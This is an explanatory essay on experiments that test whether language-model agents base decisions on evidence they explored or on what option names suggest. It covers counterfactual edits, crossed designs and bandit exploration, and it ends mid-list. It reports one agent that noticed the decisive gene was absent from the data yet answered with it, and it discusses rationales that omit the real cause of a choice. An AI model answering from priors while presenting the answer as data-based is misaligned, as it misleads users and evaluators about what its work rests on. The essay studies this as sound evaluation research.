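# Whether language-model agents decide from what they explored or from what the words suggest, and how to test it

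## What does it mean to decide from evidence rather than from names?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing again. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected 211 definitions of "agent", settled on nearly the same one, a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. People now use agents to analyse laboratory data, issue refunds and edit software, and mostly assume that an agent bases its final decision on what it finds along the way. Willison, in *building effective agents*, quotes advice from the AI company Anthropic that an agent should gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step. But the agent's options also have names, and the model learned what those names suggest before it took any action. Its choice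 can come from what it found, from the names, or from both.

In a small farming task, an agent has two plots of land, called "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The names come from plots in an experiment in *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026). For a few seasons, the agent can plant a trial crop on either plot and see the harvest. Then it has to pick one plot for good. Planting the trial crops is its exploration, meaning the actions an agent takes to learn about its options before committing to one. Its history is the record of crops and harvests it has in view when it picks, and its final decision is the pick itself.

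Before any crop is planted, the model also expects a grassland to yield more than a desert. This is a textual prior, an expectation about an option that comes from associations with its name or description rather than from the history. The model learned those associations in pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses two terms from cognitive science to distinguish the kinds of action involved. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its far side is an epistemic action because it informs the next move without changing the puzzle. Twisting one face is a pragmatic action because it changes the puzzle. A trial crop is mostly epistemic and the final pick is pragmatic, and an agent can be good at one kind of action but bad at the other.

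Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write the loop down for agents that analyse scientific data, and their notation makes it easy to see where the two influences enter. The agent has a task x and some data E. At step i it takes an action uᵢ, and the environment returns an observation oᵢ that depends on the action and on E. After n steps the history is τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ), and the answer is

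a = π_θ(x, τ)

where π_θ is the agent and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The data can reach the answer only through the observations in τ. Whatever the model learned in pre-training sits in θ. Both go into the same function and a single answer comes out, so nobody can read off from the answer how much each contributed.

### How much should a name count?

Bayes' rule gives a yardstick for how a prior and some evidence ought to combine. In its odds form it reads

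posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that Grassland is the better plot before the agent sees any harvests. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed harvests are if Grassland is better than if Desert is. The posterior odds are the odds the agent should assign after seeing the harvests.

Suppose the names alone give odds of 9:1 that Grassland is the better plot, a probability of 90%. Suppose also that the better plot has a good year two times in three and the worse plot one time in three. A good year on Desert is then twice as probable if Desert is the better plot, and so is a poor year on Grassland. If the agent sees one good year on Desert and one poor year on Grassland, the two harvests together favour Desert by 2 × 2, or 4:1, provided that one harvest does not affect the other. Multiplying 9:1 by 1:4 gives odds of 9:4 for Grassland.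 It is still more likely to be the better plot, with a probability of about 69%, even though both harvests favoured Desert.

If the agent samples for longer and the harvests come to favour Desert by 20:1, the posterior is 9:20, which gives Desert a probability of about 69%, so the agent should switch to Desert. It should switch as soon as the samples favour Desert by more than 9:1. On this invented farm, each harvest that points to Desert doubles the ratio, so the names count as much as a little over three such harvests. Three harvests (8:1) are not quite enough to justify the switch, but four (16:1) are.

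If the names are replaced with meaningless codes, say K7 and Q2, nothing favours either plot in advance. The prior odds are then 1:1, and the posterior odds depend only on the samples. They are 1:4 in one case and 1:20 in the other, so both favour Desert. With the 4:1 samples, an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly would therefore choose Grassland under the names and Desert under the codes, even though the harvests are the same.

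We need not assume that a language model carries out this multiplication, though there is some evidence that models do something like it in easy cases. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models updated their predictions about biased coins much as Bayes' rule requires after seeing flips, and attributes most of the remaining error to poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026), which also used coins, found that models usually updated in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to the middle, and larger ones frequently became too confident. The sides of a coin have far weaker associations than a desert does, so neither result settles what happens on the farm.

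### What a correct choice leaves open

Suppose Grassland is the better plot and the harvests show it. An agent that studies the harvests picks Grassland, and so does an agent that never looks at them and chooses by name. Anyone who scores only the final decision gives both agents full marks.

Zhang and Li give a short proof of this. For any agent's run, with its complete history and answer, one can always describe two agents that would both have produced exactly that run, but if the data had been different, one would have followed the altered data and the other would have repeated its old answer. A judge who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, however carefully the judge reads the history, because it is identical for both.

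In practice, agents sometimes answer from names rather than evidence. In one of their runs, they asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, and gave it a dataset from which they had deleted the right answer, a gene called PECAM1. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". This answer received full marks on the benchmark, the standard set of test questions that included the item. Across 18 such questions, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it, so they could have earned most of their score without opening a file.

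*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in office work. A customer asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge. The agent refunds the correct charge for the correct amount, and the payment system confirms the refund, but the agent never checked that the charge was a duplicate.

The odds example also shows that an agent can be right to follow a name against its evidence. Given its prior, the agent should pick Grassland even after harvests that favour Desert by 4:1. On a real farm, the name "Arid Desert" is information about the land, and a sensible farmer would want more than two harvests before ignoring it. So to show that an agent made a mistake by siding with a name, a critic also has to show that the evidence was strong enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. This is easy if harvests carry no noise, because one crop on each plot then settles the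 matter and should override any prior short of certainty.

Zhang and Li consider this defence for their own agents, which often kept the original answer when the data had come to support a different one. They grant that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. That counts against the idea that the agents weighed the data and rejected them, but doesn't rule it out, since an agent may not write down everything that affected its choice.

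### Changing the evidence and changing the words

If a single run cannot show what a decision depends on, the definition has to refer to other runs. A decision is grounded if it changes when the relevant evidence changes and stays the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Both conditions are counterfactual, because they concern what the agent would have done with a different history or different names.

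Zhang and Li test the evidence half with three kinds of edit. They first choose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, for instance the cell type in which a given gene is most active. A null edit leaves the supported answer unchanged, so the agent should keep its answer. A flip makes the data support a different option, so the agent should switch to that option. A withdrawal removes the support for any answer, so the agent should change its answer or say that the data don't settle the question.

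The requirement about wording is the older and simpler of the two. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "semantic invariance" to mean that an agent gives consistent outputs for inputs with the same meaning. Names need a slightly stronger version of this, because "Arid Desert" and "Lush Meadow" have different meanings. The wording is irrelevant only because the experimenter has made sure that the name carries no information about the harvest. It is fair to ask of each experiment whether the agent has any way of knowing that.

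On the farm, with harvests that strongly favour the Desert plot, the edits and the responses to them look like this:

| Edit | Decision that rests on the harvests | Decision that rests on the names |
|---|---|---|
| None | Desert | Grassland |
| Shuffle the order of the harvest records | Desert | Grassland |
| Delete the harvests | The agent says it cannot tell, or falls back on the names | Grassland |
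| Exchange the harvests of the two plots | Grassland | Grassland |
| Rename "Arid Desert" as "Lush Meadow", harvests untouched | The same plot as before | May move to the renamed plot |

Falling back on the names once the harvests have gone is no failure. There is nothing else left to go on.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) reports roughly the result we would expect from an agent that decides from evidence. In matched controls on one agent, changing which pieces of evidence it saw changed its decisions, but changing only their order did not. The study presents this as a weakness. Whoever selects the evidence can steer an agent that responds to it.

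Zhang and Li count a correct answer as evidence-grounded only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is withdrawn and changes its answer to match when the evidence is flipped. By this measure, the Claude agents' accuracy falls from 95% to 41%. An agent that already knew the answer can still pass, as long as it would have changed its answer if the data had contradicted it.

An agent can reason perfectly and still fail the test when the evidence is weak. In the odds example, the agent has a 9:1 prior for Grassland and sees samples that favour Grassland by 4:1, so it picks Grassland at 36:1. If the harvests are exchanged so that the samples favour Desert by 4:1, it still picks Grassland, at 9:4. Grounding and rationality are therefore different properties, and they coincide only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. A test with weaker evidence cannot distinguish a sensible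 agent with a firm prior from one that never read the harvests.

### Exploring, noticing, deciding, explaining

People who ask whether an agent "used the evidence" often have one of four questions in mind and answer another.

An agent can decide faithfully from its history and still not have explored enough. If the name leads it to plant every trial crop on Grassland, its history is lopsided and it never learns what Desert could do. Liu and colleagues give the standard rule for when to keep exploring, which is to take another epistemic action when the expected improvement in the later decision outweighs the resources the action uses. At posterior odds of 9:4, another pair of harvests could reverse the choice, so the agent should probably not commit yet if trial crops use few resources.

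The harvest figures may be in the agent's history without the agent ever noticing them. The usual sign that it noticed them is that it mentions them in what it writes, though a mention doesn't prove it.

An agent can find relevant evidence without basing its choice on it. The PECAM1 agent noticed that the gene was missing and went ahead anyway, which Zhang and Li call "noticing without acting". In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) found that agents that came across a complete solution to their task often did not use it. Only the counterfactual edits show whether what an agent found determined its choice. The history shows what information the agent had and what it did next, but as Lin and colleagues point out, neither establishes what the model internally relied on.

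An agent's rationale is the reasoning it writes before or after its decision. The rationale is faithful if it names the factors that in fact changed the decision. It is unfaithful if, for example, the agent picks Grassland because of the name and then writes a paragraph about yields. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting one sentence in favour of the runner-up action can shift which action a model prefers. Written reasoning can therefore influence a choice, but it may still omit the factor that influenced the choice most.

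A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the next, because nearly every combination of good and bad answers is possible. For example, an agent can explore thoroughly and ignore the results, or explore badly and give an honest account of a poor decision.

This matters because people increasingly infer a model's preferences or character from its choices in an environment. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models a tour of four rooms of letters and interpreted their later choices between rooms as preferences, on the stated assumption that the behaviour reflects preferences and not, say, a tendency to please people. Saying that a model prefers one room after seeing all four implies that what it saw led to its choice. If a label or phrase in the prompt led to the choice instead, the model does favour those words, and someone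 may want to know that. But this gives little reason to expect the same choice if the options were renamed, and most claims about a model's preferences or character depend on that expectation.

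## How can an experiment separate the two influences?

An experimenter can separate the influence of the evidence from that of the names with a crossed design, which varies each while holding the other fixed. The harvests can favour either of the farm's two plots, A or B, and so can the names, which makes four combinations, or cells. The names are helpful in the two cells where their ordinary meaning agrees with the harvests, and misleading in the other two. The experimenter runs the agent many times in each cell and counts how often it picks plot A.

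The design only works if the experimenter knows which option the evidence favours. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models represent what lies ahead of a decision, uses small symbolic graphs. Each graph offers two opening actions, and each action leads through its own branch to a reward. A program separate from the model traces every path to find the better action, and a second program checks the answer. The experimenter can then move or rename states without changing which action is better, and so detect a model that merely prefers certain words.

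### The arithmetic of a crossed design

The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of runs in which the agent picks plot A.

| | Names favour A | Names favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours A | 95% | 60% |
| Evidence favours B | 45% | 10% |

Comparing the rows within each column and averaging the differences gives the effect of the evidence, and comparing the columns within each row gives the effect of the names.

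evidence effect = ½ [(95 − 45) + (60 − 10)] = 50 points

name effect = ½ [(95 − 60) + (45 − 10)] = 35 points

interaction = (95 − 60) − (45 − 10) = 0 points

The interaction measures how much more names matter under one state of the evidence than under the other. Here names matter equally under both, so the interaction is zero.

If the experimenter had used only helpful labels, with A as the better plot, the test would have shown 95% success and missed the 35-point name effect. Adding the other helpful cell would barely change the result, since the agent is right in 90% of runs there. With misleading labels, it is right in only 60% and 55% of runs. Some experiments also include a condition with no meaningful names. Austin and colleagues, for example, compared helpful labels with random strings.

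With 100 runs in each cell, chance alone moves these estimates a fair amount. The variance of a proportion p over n runs is p(1 − p)/n. Each effect is half of a sum of four proportions, some with a minus sign, so its standard error is

½ √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 100] = ½ √0.00625 ≈ 0.040

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.077, or roughly 8 points. The interval is about 42 to 58 points for the evidence effect and about 27 to 43 for the name effect. The interaction has no factor of ½, so its interval is twice as wide, about ±15 points. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a moderate interaction in either direction. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes four times as many runs.

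The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs come from ten farms, with ten runs on each, runs on the same farm will resemble one another and the true interval will usually be wider.

The zero interaction also depends on the scale. Favourable names raise the agent's odds from 3:2 to 19:1 in the top row, a factor of about 13, and from 1:9 to 9:11 in the bottom row, a factor of about 7. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so someone testing whether an agent combines names and evidence that way would find an interaction in the same four numbers.

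*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports a real experiment with this layout, except that it varies a sentence in the instructions instead of a name. Three commercial agents analysed 160 samples of return data and had to conclude whether a signal for timing investments was genuine. The signal explained 0, 0.5, 1 or 2% of the variation in returns. Each agent saw the same samples under three instructions: a neutral one, one with an added sentence that prior research indicates a genuine signal, and one with an added sentence that timing is very unlikely to work. The table gives the share of samples in which each agent concluded that the signal was genuine.

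| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

One sentence moved the conclusions by 29 to 53 points. Some of that movement may be reasonable, because a report of earlier research is some evidence. The optimistic sentence also led to more positive conclusions on samples that contained no signal, but this could happen to a sensible analyst with noisy data too. The experiment therefore shows that the sentence had a large effect, but not how much of that effect was a mistake.

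### Names can also change the evidence

If an agent explores for itself, the experimenter controls which plot really yields more but not which harvests the agent sees. If one plot has an attractive name, the agent may plant five of its six trial crops there. Runs with different names then also differ in the harvests the agent saw, and either difference could change the final decision.

An experimenter can measure the total effect of names, through both exploration and the final decision, by changing the names before exploration starts and comparing the final decisions. Measuring only the effect at the final decision requires a fixed history, which the experimenter records once and shows again under different labels.

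A little notation shows how the two fit together. Write P(x, y) for the share of runs in which the agent picks plot A when the names it sees at the decision favour x and its history comes from exploration under names that favoured y. Then

total effect = P(A, A) − P(B, B) = [P(A, A) − P(B, A)] + [P(B, A) − P(B, B)]

The left-hand bracket compares cases with the same histories but different names, so it gives the effect that names have at the decision. The right-hand bracket gives the effect that names have through exploration, because the names there are the same and only the histories differ.

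In the bottom row of the invented table, P(A, A) is 45% and P(B, B) is 10%. If the agent explored for itself, the experimenter can take the histories collected under names that favour A, change the names to ones that favour B, and ask for a decision. If the agent now picks A in 30% of runs, 15 points of the 35-point difference come from the names' effect on the decision and 20 from their effect on exploration. Both versions of the swap are worth running, because starting from the histories collected under names that favour B may give a different split. That would mean the names' effect on the decision depends on what the agent has found.

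Someone who plans to use the agent as it is needs to know the total effect. A developer who wants to repair it needs the two influences measured separately, because better exploration won't help an agent that ignores what it finds, and neutral wording at the decision won't help an agent that never sampled the second plot.

Comparing only the runs in which the agent happened to sample both plots equally is a poor substitute for fixing the history, because the names influenced which runs those were. Under misleading names, an agent that samples evenly may be unusually careful in that run, so the selected runs are no longer comparable across conditions. The same problem arose in the experiment on return data, where some of Terra's forecasting models exploited an accidental duplication in the artificial data, 17 of them under the optimistic sentence, 19 under the neutral instruction and five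 under the sceptical one. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* keeps these runs because the instruction had affected how many there were and dropping them would distort the comparison.

### What a fixed history costs

A fixed history removes the agent's control over what it learns. Liu and colleagues list three ways an agent may prepare for a decision: acquiring evidence it lacks, transforming the evidence it has into a more useful form, and probing a system to see how it responds. An agent with a fixed history can only transform the evidence it is given, which may not include a comparison it would have chosen to make.

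Fixing the history can bias the measured name effect in either direction. An agent that would have planted one more crop on the Desert plot has to decide without that result, and may rely on the name because it has nothing better to use. The fixed history then makes names look more important than they would be in ordinary use. But if names mainly influence what the agent explores, the fixed history leaves out most of their effect. In the invented split, it would miss 20 of the 35 points.

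It is better to use several histories with evidence of different strengths, because a single history shows the name's influence at only one strength. The agent's own notes also need checking, because a remark such as "poor soil, as expected" carries the old name's associations into the new condition even after the experimenter has replaced every label.

### Moving scores, records and names one at a time

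Each record in a history has a label, a score and a position, and a decision could depend on any of them. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) change one relationship among these at a time in recorded histories. The method does not need access to the model's internals.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra chooses among four strategies for selecting 24 training examples for a small classifier. The tasks use public data on breast tumours and wine quality. The agent sees a history of 24 earlier records, each showing one strategy and the score it earned, but not the scores the other strategies would have earned. One set of labels is readable, and the other consists of opaque single-character codes. The experiment combines 48 groups of tasks, five forms of the history, four ways of naming, two sets of labels and two repeats, for a total of 3,840 requests, each containing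 four decisions.

The table shows how much each edit changed Astra's decisions, after correcting for random variation. On this scale, 0 means no change beyond that variation and 1 means a complete change.

| Edit | What the edit changes | Readable labels | Opaque labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign the scores among the records | Which strategy earned which score | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Move intact strategy–score pairs | Only the position of the records | 0.000 | 0.000 |
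| Move the labels over unmoved scores | Which strategy earned which score, and positions | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| Rename in the history only | Which option on the menu each record refers to | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rename in the history and the menu | Only the words | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Reassigning scores and moving intact pairs both put the scores in the same new order, but only moving the pairs keeps each score with its original label. Astra's decisions changed only when the scores were reassigned, so Astra was responding to which strategy had earned which score, not to the order of the records.

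The two kinds of renaming are easy to confuse, but they have very different effects. If the experimenter exchanges two names in both the history and the menu, every strategy keeps its record under a new name. If the experimenter exchanges them only in the history, a strategy's good scores appear under another strategy's name, and an agent that reads the scores should switch. A complete change of decision after history-only renaming is therefore a sign of grounding. An experimenter who replaces names in one place and forgets the other changes the evidence as well as the words.

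Consistent renaming cannot show by itself that an agent uses scores. An agent that always picks the most frequent label in the history would also keep its choice when the names change everywhere and switch when they change only in the history. Xu and colleagues therefore built histories on which five simple rules disagree: pick the strategy with the highest average score, the highest total, the most records, the latest record or the best single score. Astra's choices matched the highest average every time, both before and after the scores were exchanged. The next-best rule, the highest total, matched 64% of choices before the exchange and 62% after. Choosing by the average also explains why reassigning the scores gave 0.807 and not 1. In about a fifth of cases, the same strategy must still have had the best average, so the average rule would not predict a switch.

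Smaller effects need the same caution, because a model may change few choices when few need to change. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, changed only about a third of its choices overall when its scores moved. It changed 83% of its choices where the move gave a different strategy the best average, and under 1% elsewhere. An experimenter who reports how often decisions follow altered evidence should also report how often the alteration called for a different decision.

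### Repeat runs as the baseline

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions will change between two conditions even if the edit had no effect. When Xu and colleagues removed the history, the prompts became identical across conditions, yet Sol's choices still differed between them in 25 to 28% of cases. An experimenter who hadn't repeated identical prompts might have reported that difference as a label effect.

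Their correction uses two runs in each condition:

T = (disagreement between runs in different conditions) − (average disagreement between repeats in the same condition)

A second experiment, in which Astra planned a series of model tests, shows why comparing against repeats matters. After consistent renaming, 32% of its first choices differed from those under the original names. But repeats under the original names differed from each other 31% of the time, and repeats under the new names 42% of the time. These average 36%, so T is −0.04, and there is no sign that the names mattered. After the scores were reassigned, 99% of first choices differed, against an average of 28% between repeats, so T is 0.71.

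T is not a difference in percentage points. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of choosing option a in the two conditions, its expected value is

½ Σ [p(a) − q(a)]²

The invented farm agent picks A in 95% of runs under one set of names and 60% under the other, so T is ½ (0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.12. A name effect of 35 points looks rather small on this scale.

### What happens when the scores are removed

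The experimenters also hid the scores and left only the list of strategies tried. Renaming the strategies in both the history and the menu then gave a T of 0.125 with readable labels and −0.003 with opaque ones. The names had made no difference alongside informative scores, but they did once the scores were hidden, provided the labels were readable. A T of 0.125 could come from roughly a 35-point shift between two options in every task or from a complete reversal in one task out of eight, and the average doesn't distinguish the two.

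Renaming only the history had a much smaller effect than before (0.135 with readable labels and 0.021 with opaque ones) because the records no longer showed which strategy had done well.

This is roughly how a sensible agent would behave, and it is good evidence that Astra can decide from a history when the history is clear. It is weaker evidence about how Astra behaves when names strongly suggest a different choice from the history. None of the strategy labels implied success in the way that "Productive Grassland" does, and Xu and colleagues did not vary how strongly the names favoured an option. The menu also kept its descriptions of the strategies, so even the opaque condition contained some meaningful text. Xu and colleagues caution that finding zero change on these histories does not establish that Astra never responds to names.

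The result also comes from one model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changed 15% of its choices when intact pairs moved to new positions, compared with at most 2% for three versions of GPT-5.6. The protocols differed, so model size may not explain the difference, but experimenters evidently have to control record order.

### From fixed histories back to agents that explore

The planning experiment also tests how well results from fixed histories carry over to an agent that can run new trials. The agent began with recorded trials of eight out of 96 possible model configurations, ran three new trials of its choice, and submitted one configuration. The experimenters altered only the initial record, so the new trials gave accurate results that could counter any false impression from that record before the agent made its final decision.

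The new trial results did not correct the effect of the false scores. When the initial scores were attached to the wrong configurations, T was 0.71 for the first new trial and 0.88 for the submission, and the agent's average score on unseen test data fell from 0.618 to 0.359. Random search did better with the same false record, scoring 0.443. It tried three configurations at random and submitted whichever of the eleven had the best displayed score. The agent's test score barely changed when each configuration was moved together with its score (0.617) or when everything was renamed consistently (0.619).

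A misleading record did less lasting harm in a code-repair experiment. Astra had four earlier test results and twelve candidate patches, and could run three more tests before submitting a patch. False scores in the initial record changed its first test in 60% of comparisons but its submission in only 17%, without a correction for repeats. The lasting effect may have been smaller because Astra could read the patches' source code. The average score on hidden tests fell by 0.125, but this loss is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks and the interval for the change ran from −0.292 to 0.

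A fixed history would have been enough to measure the first response in both experiments, but not to predict that the effect would grow in one and mostly disappear in the other.

### Decisive facts and plausible formats

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether an action follows the information that ought to decide it. Jia calls this "causal state binding". It is close to a grounded decision, but the deciding information is usually a reason, a remembered commitment or a prohibition rather than a result the agent found by exploring.

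The agent must answer with one of six action codes, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Before each run, the experimenter fixes which code would be correct after the change and keeps it out of the prompt. The score for each type of information is the rate of correct actions after relevant changes minus the rate of unnecessary switches after irrelevant changes. Without this subtraction, an agent that switches after every change would look responsive.

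The main comparison covers 57,816 records from seven collections of prompts. In all seven, an agent with explicit memory, reasons and vetoes scored at least 83 points higher on the combined measure than a version that had these switched off and sampled more randomly. Jia acknowledges that this comparison gives the structured agent more of the relevant information, so its success is not very surprising.

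His controls are more informative. Four open models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Mistral model, each produced 126,000 answers. The structured condition was more accurate, on average, than each of these:

- prompts without the structured fields, by 55 points
- answers drawn at the same overall frequencies without seeing the decisive information, by 59 points
- prompts with decisive information from a different event, by 90 points

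The control with matched action frequencies rules out the possibility that the agent succeeds just by knowing which actions are common. The control that uses information from another event keeps the prompt's length and appearance the same and removes only the information's connection to the case being tested.

Deleting the targeted component had a surprisingly small effect, 4 points on average. A stricter deletion on the largest Qwen model removed the decisive information more completely, and accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Jia attributes the weak result to a flaw in the design of the original deletion. That is plausible, and other withdrawal tests could have the same problem, since an agent may keep its answer because the same information is still available elsewhere in the prompt.

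In a smaller test with gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, a prompt with only the decisive field gave 100% accuracy, while the best prompt without it gave 21%. The field contained the action code itself, so the models may have done little more than copy it. The test therefore shows that they follow an explicit instruction, but not that they can work out what a set of observations implies. When the field came from another event, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and qwen3-max 53%.

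Jia also tried a task in which the answer was not supplied. Six models had to find the file responsible for each of 300 real software bugs. He predicted their successes from features that included the length of the rationale, the model's stated confidence and how much its answers varied. Adding a binding score raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.935. The AUC is the probability that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the binding score measures something beyond a fluent or confident answer. But runs that followed scrambled information did not count as successes, so the definition of success may overlap with the binding score. The task also tested only whether models could find the right file, not whether they could fix the bug.

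He concludes from these results that the format of a plausible rationale is not enough to predict whether the stated reasons control the action. In the direct test, every version of the agent had the same form to fill in, with spaces for reasons, memory, vetoes and a final rationale. Some versions filled it in only after choosing, and others received random content or content from another event. In all seven collections, the normal structured version scored higher than all seven controls on an index of how well the fields matched the action.

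The index only weakly supports that conclusion, because its scoring rule took into account how each form was produced and gave lower scores to the random, scrambled and after-the-fact ones. Part of the gap therefore came from the rule itself. The versions that filled in the form afterwards support a narrower conclusion without the index. They produced a complete set of reasons in the required format, but those written reasons cannot have influenced a choice the agent had already made.

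## Do option names change what agents explore and choose?

The farm with two plots is a small case of a standard problem in statistics and machine learning, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with different, unknown average payouts and repeatedly chooses which one to play. Each play pays something and gives information about that machine only. Researchers distinguish exploring, which means trying machines to learn about them, from exploiting, which means playing the one that looks best so far. A player who starts exploiting too early may miss the best machine, while one who keeps exploring wastes plays on bad ones.

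They usually score a player by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the option chosen in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

If the best plot yields 75 a season and the worst yields 25, ten seasons on the worst plot give a regret of 500. Dividing by this maximum puts regret on a scale from 0 (always the best plot) to 1 (always the worst).

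One well-known way to keep regret low is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. The version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, UCB1, tries every option once and then always picks the option i with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here x̄ᵢ is the average reward from option i (between 0 and 1), nᵢ is the number of times the rule has picked it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after ten seasons Grassland has averaged 0.6 over eight plantings and Desert 0.5 over two. Grassland scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and Desert scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so UCB1 picks Desert next, even though its average is lower. Desert's bonus shrinks each time it is picked.

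The UCB formula doesn't use the plots' names, so renaming the plots doesn't change its choices. That makes UCB a useful baseline for an agent that sees the same rewards but also sees the names.

### Exploring when names give no help

An agent can explore badly even when no option name misleads it. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on repeated choices among five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompts differed in several ways, including whether they hinted at the need to explore, whether they listed every past result or summarised the results for each button, and whether they asked the model to reason before answering. The main experiments covered 48 combinations of prompt design and randomness setting for GPT-3.5, 32 for Llama 2 and ten for GPT-4.

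The only setup that explored well was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised results and a repeated request to reason step by step, and it failed without the summary.

Most of the failures were what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call "suffix failures", in which the model never chooses the best option again after some round. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in over 60% of its 500-round runs. In 50% of its 100-round runs, it never chose the best button in the second half, compared with 2% for UCB and 48% for a "greedy" rule that tries each button once and then always takes the one with the best average so far. The greedy rule can permanently stop choosing the best button after one unlucky press. "Suffix" here means the last part of a run and is unrelated to suffix neutralisation, where it means a piece of text that may favour an answer.

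These models are long out of date, but later work has found related problems. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Tools and summaries helped the models exploit existing data, but the models still did worse than a simple linear regression. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies beat the models on every task and at every limit on the number of tries.

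In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that has to divide a fixed number of noisy measurements between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. They scrambled the real protein data so that no model could answer from memory. Three of the five models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. Another model re-tested too little on an artificial dataset, relying on single readings. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing.

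So an agent may do worse than UCB because it explores poorly, whatever the options are called. To measure the effect of the names, an experimenter has to compare how the same agent behaves with the original names and with meaningless ones.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, removed meaning from the task names. Their agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and some tasks require others first, just as cooking pasta requires finding the pasta. Each task is named with a code such as YK2A, so the agent can't guess the order from general knowledge.

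At each step, Park and colleagues work out which destinations would be productive, given what the agent has found so far:

- If no known task is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, so the productive destinations are the unvisited cells next to ones it has visited.
- If the final goal is ready, the only productive destination is the goal.
- If some other task is ready, the agent may either complete it or explore, as long as there are still cells to explore.

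A step that brings the agent no closer to any productive destination is an error. This test alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a staleness score for the path since the agent last made progress,

S = c + e + n

where c counts the loops in the path, e counts every passage between the same two cells beyond the second, and n counts every visit to the same cell beyond the second. The first two are free because a sensible search may have to enter a dead end and come back. When there are several productive destinations, a step that raises S is also an error. An error counts against exploration, exploitation or both, depending on what the agent ought to have been doing.

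Across 13 models, a linear fit on the logarithm of exploration error explained 95% of the variation in success rates, while the same kind of fit for exploitation error explained less than 1%. The link between exploration and success is partly due to the test's design, because an agent can't complete a task it never found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so not every model explores poorly on this test.

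GPT-4.1 also did much better with help exploring. Adding a sentence that told it to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence that told it to prioritise exploitation lowered the rate to 50%. Giving it a running summary of the map and the tasks raised the rate from 63% to 93%, similar to how the summarised results had helped GPT-4 two years earlier.

Park and colleagues then restored meaningful names, using simple pasta recipes. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with or without meaningful names, but its exploitation errors fell from 0.091 to 0.015 per relevant step while its exploration errors rose from 0.181 to 0.241. Park and colleagues think the names led it to rely more on information it already had. That may be right, but the result comes from one model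 on one kind of task. They also didn't test recipes whose names suggested the wrong order, so the experiment can't show what happens when the names conflict with the map.

### Helpful and misleading labels in a bandit

Austin and colleagues tested that conflict. In each of ten turns, an agent chooses one of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Before each turn, it sees how often it has picked each option and the average reward so far. In one scenario, the options are fields on a farm. In another, they are clothes to recommend to a user whose preferences and climate the prompt describes. In the third, the prompt explicitly describes the task as a bandit problem.

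There are four kinds of label:

- random codes, such as f4tjo5
- adjectives, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- ranks: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
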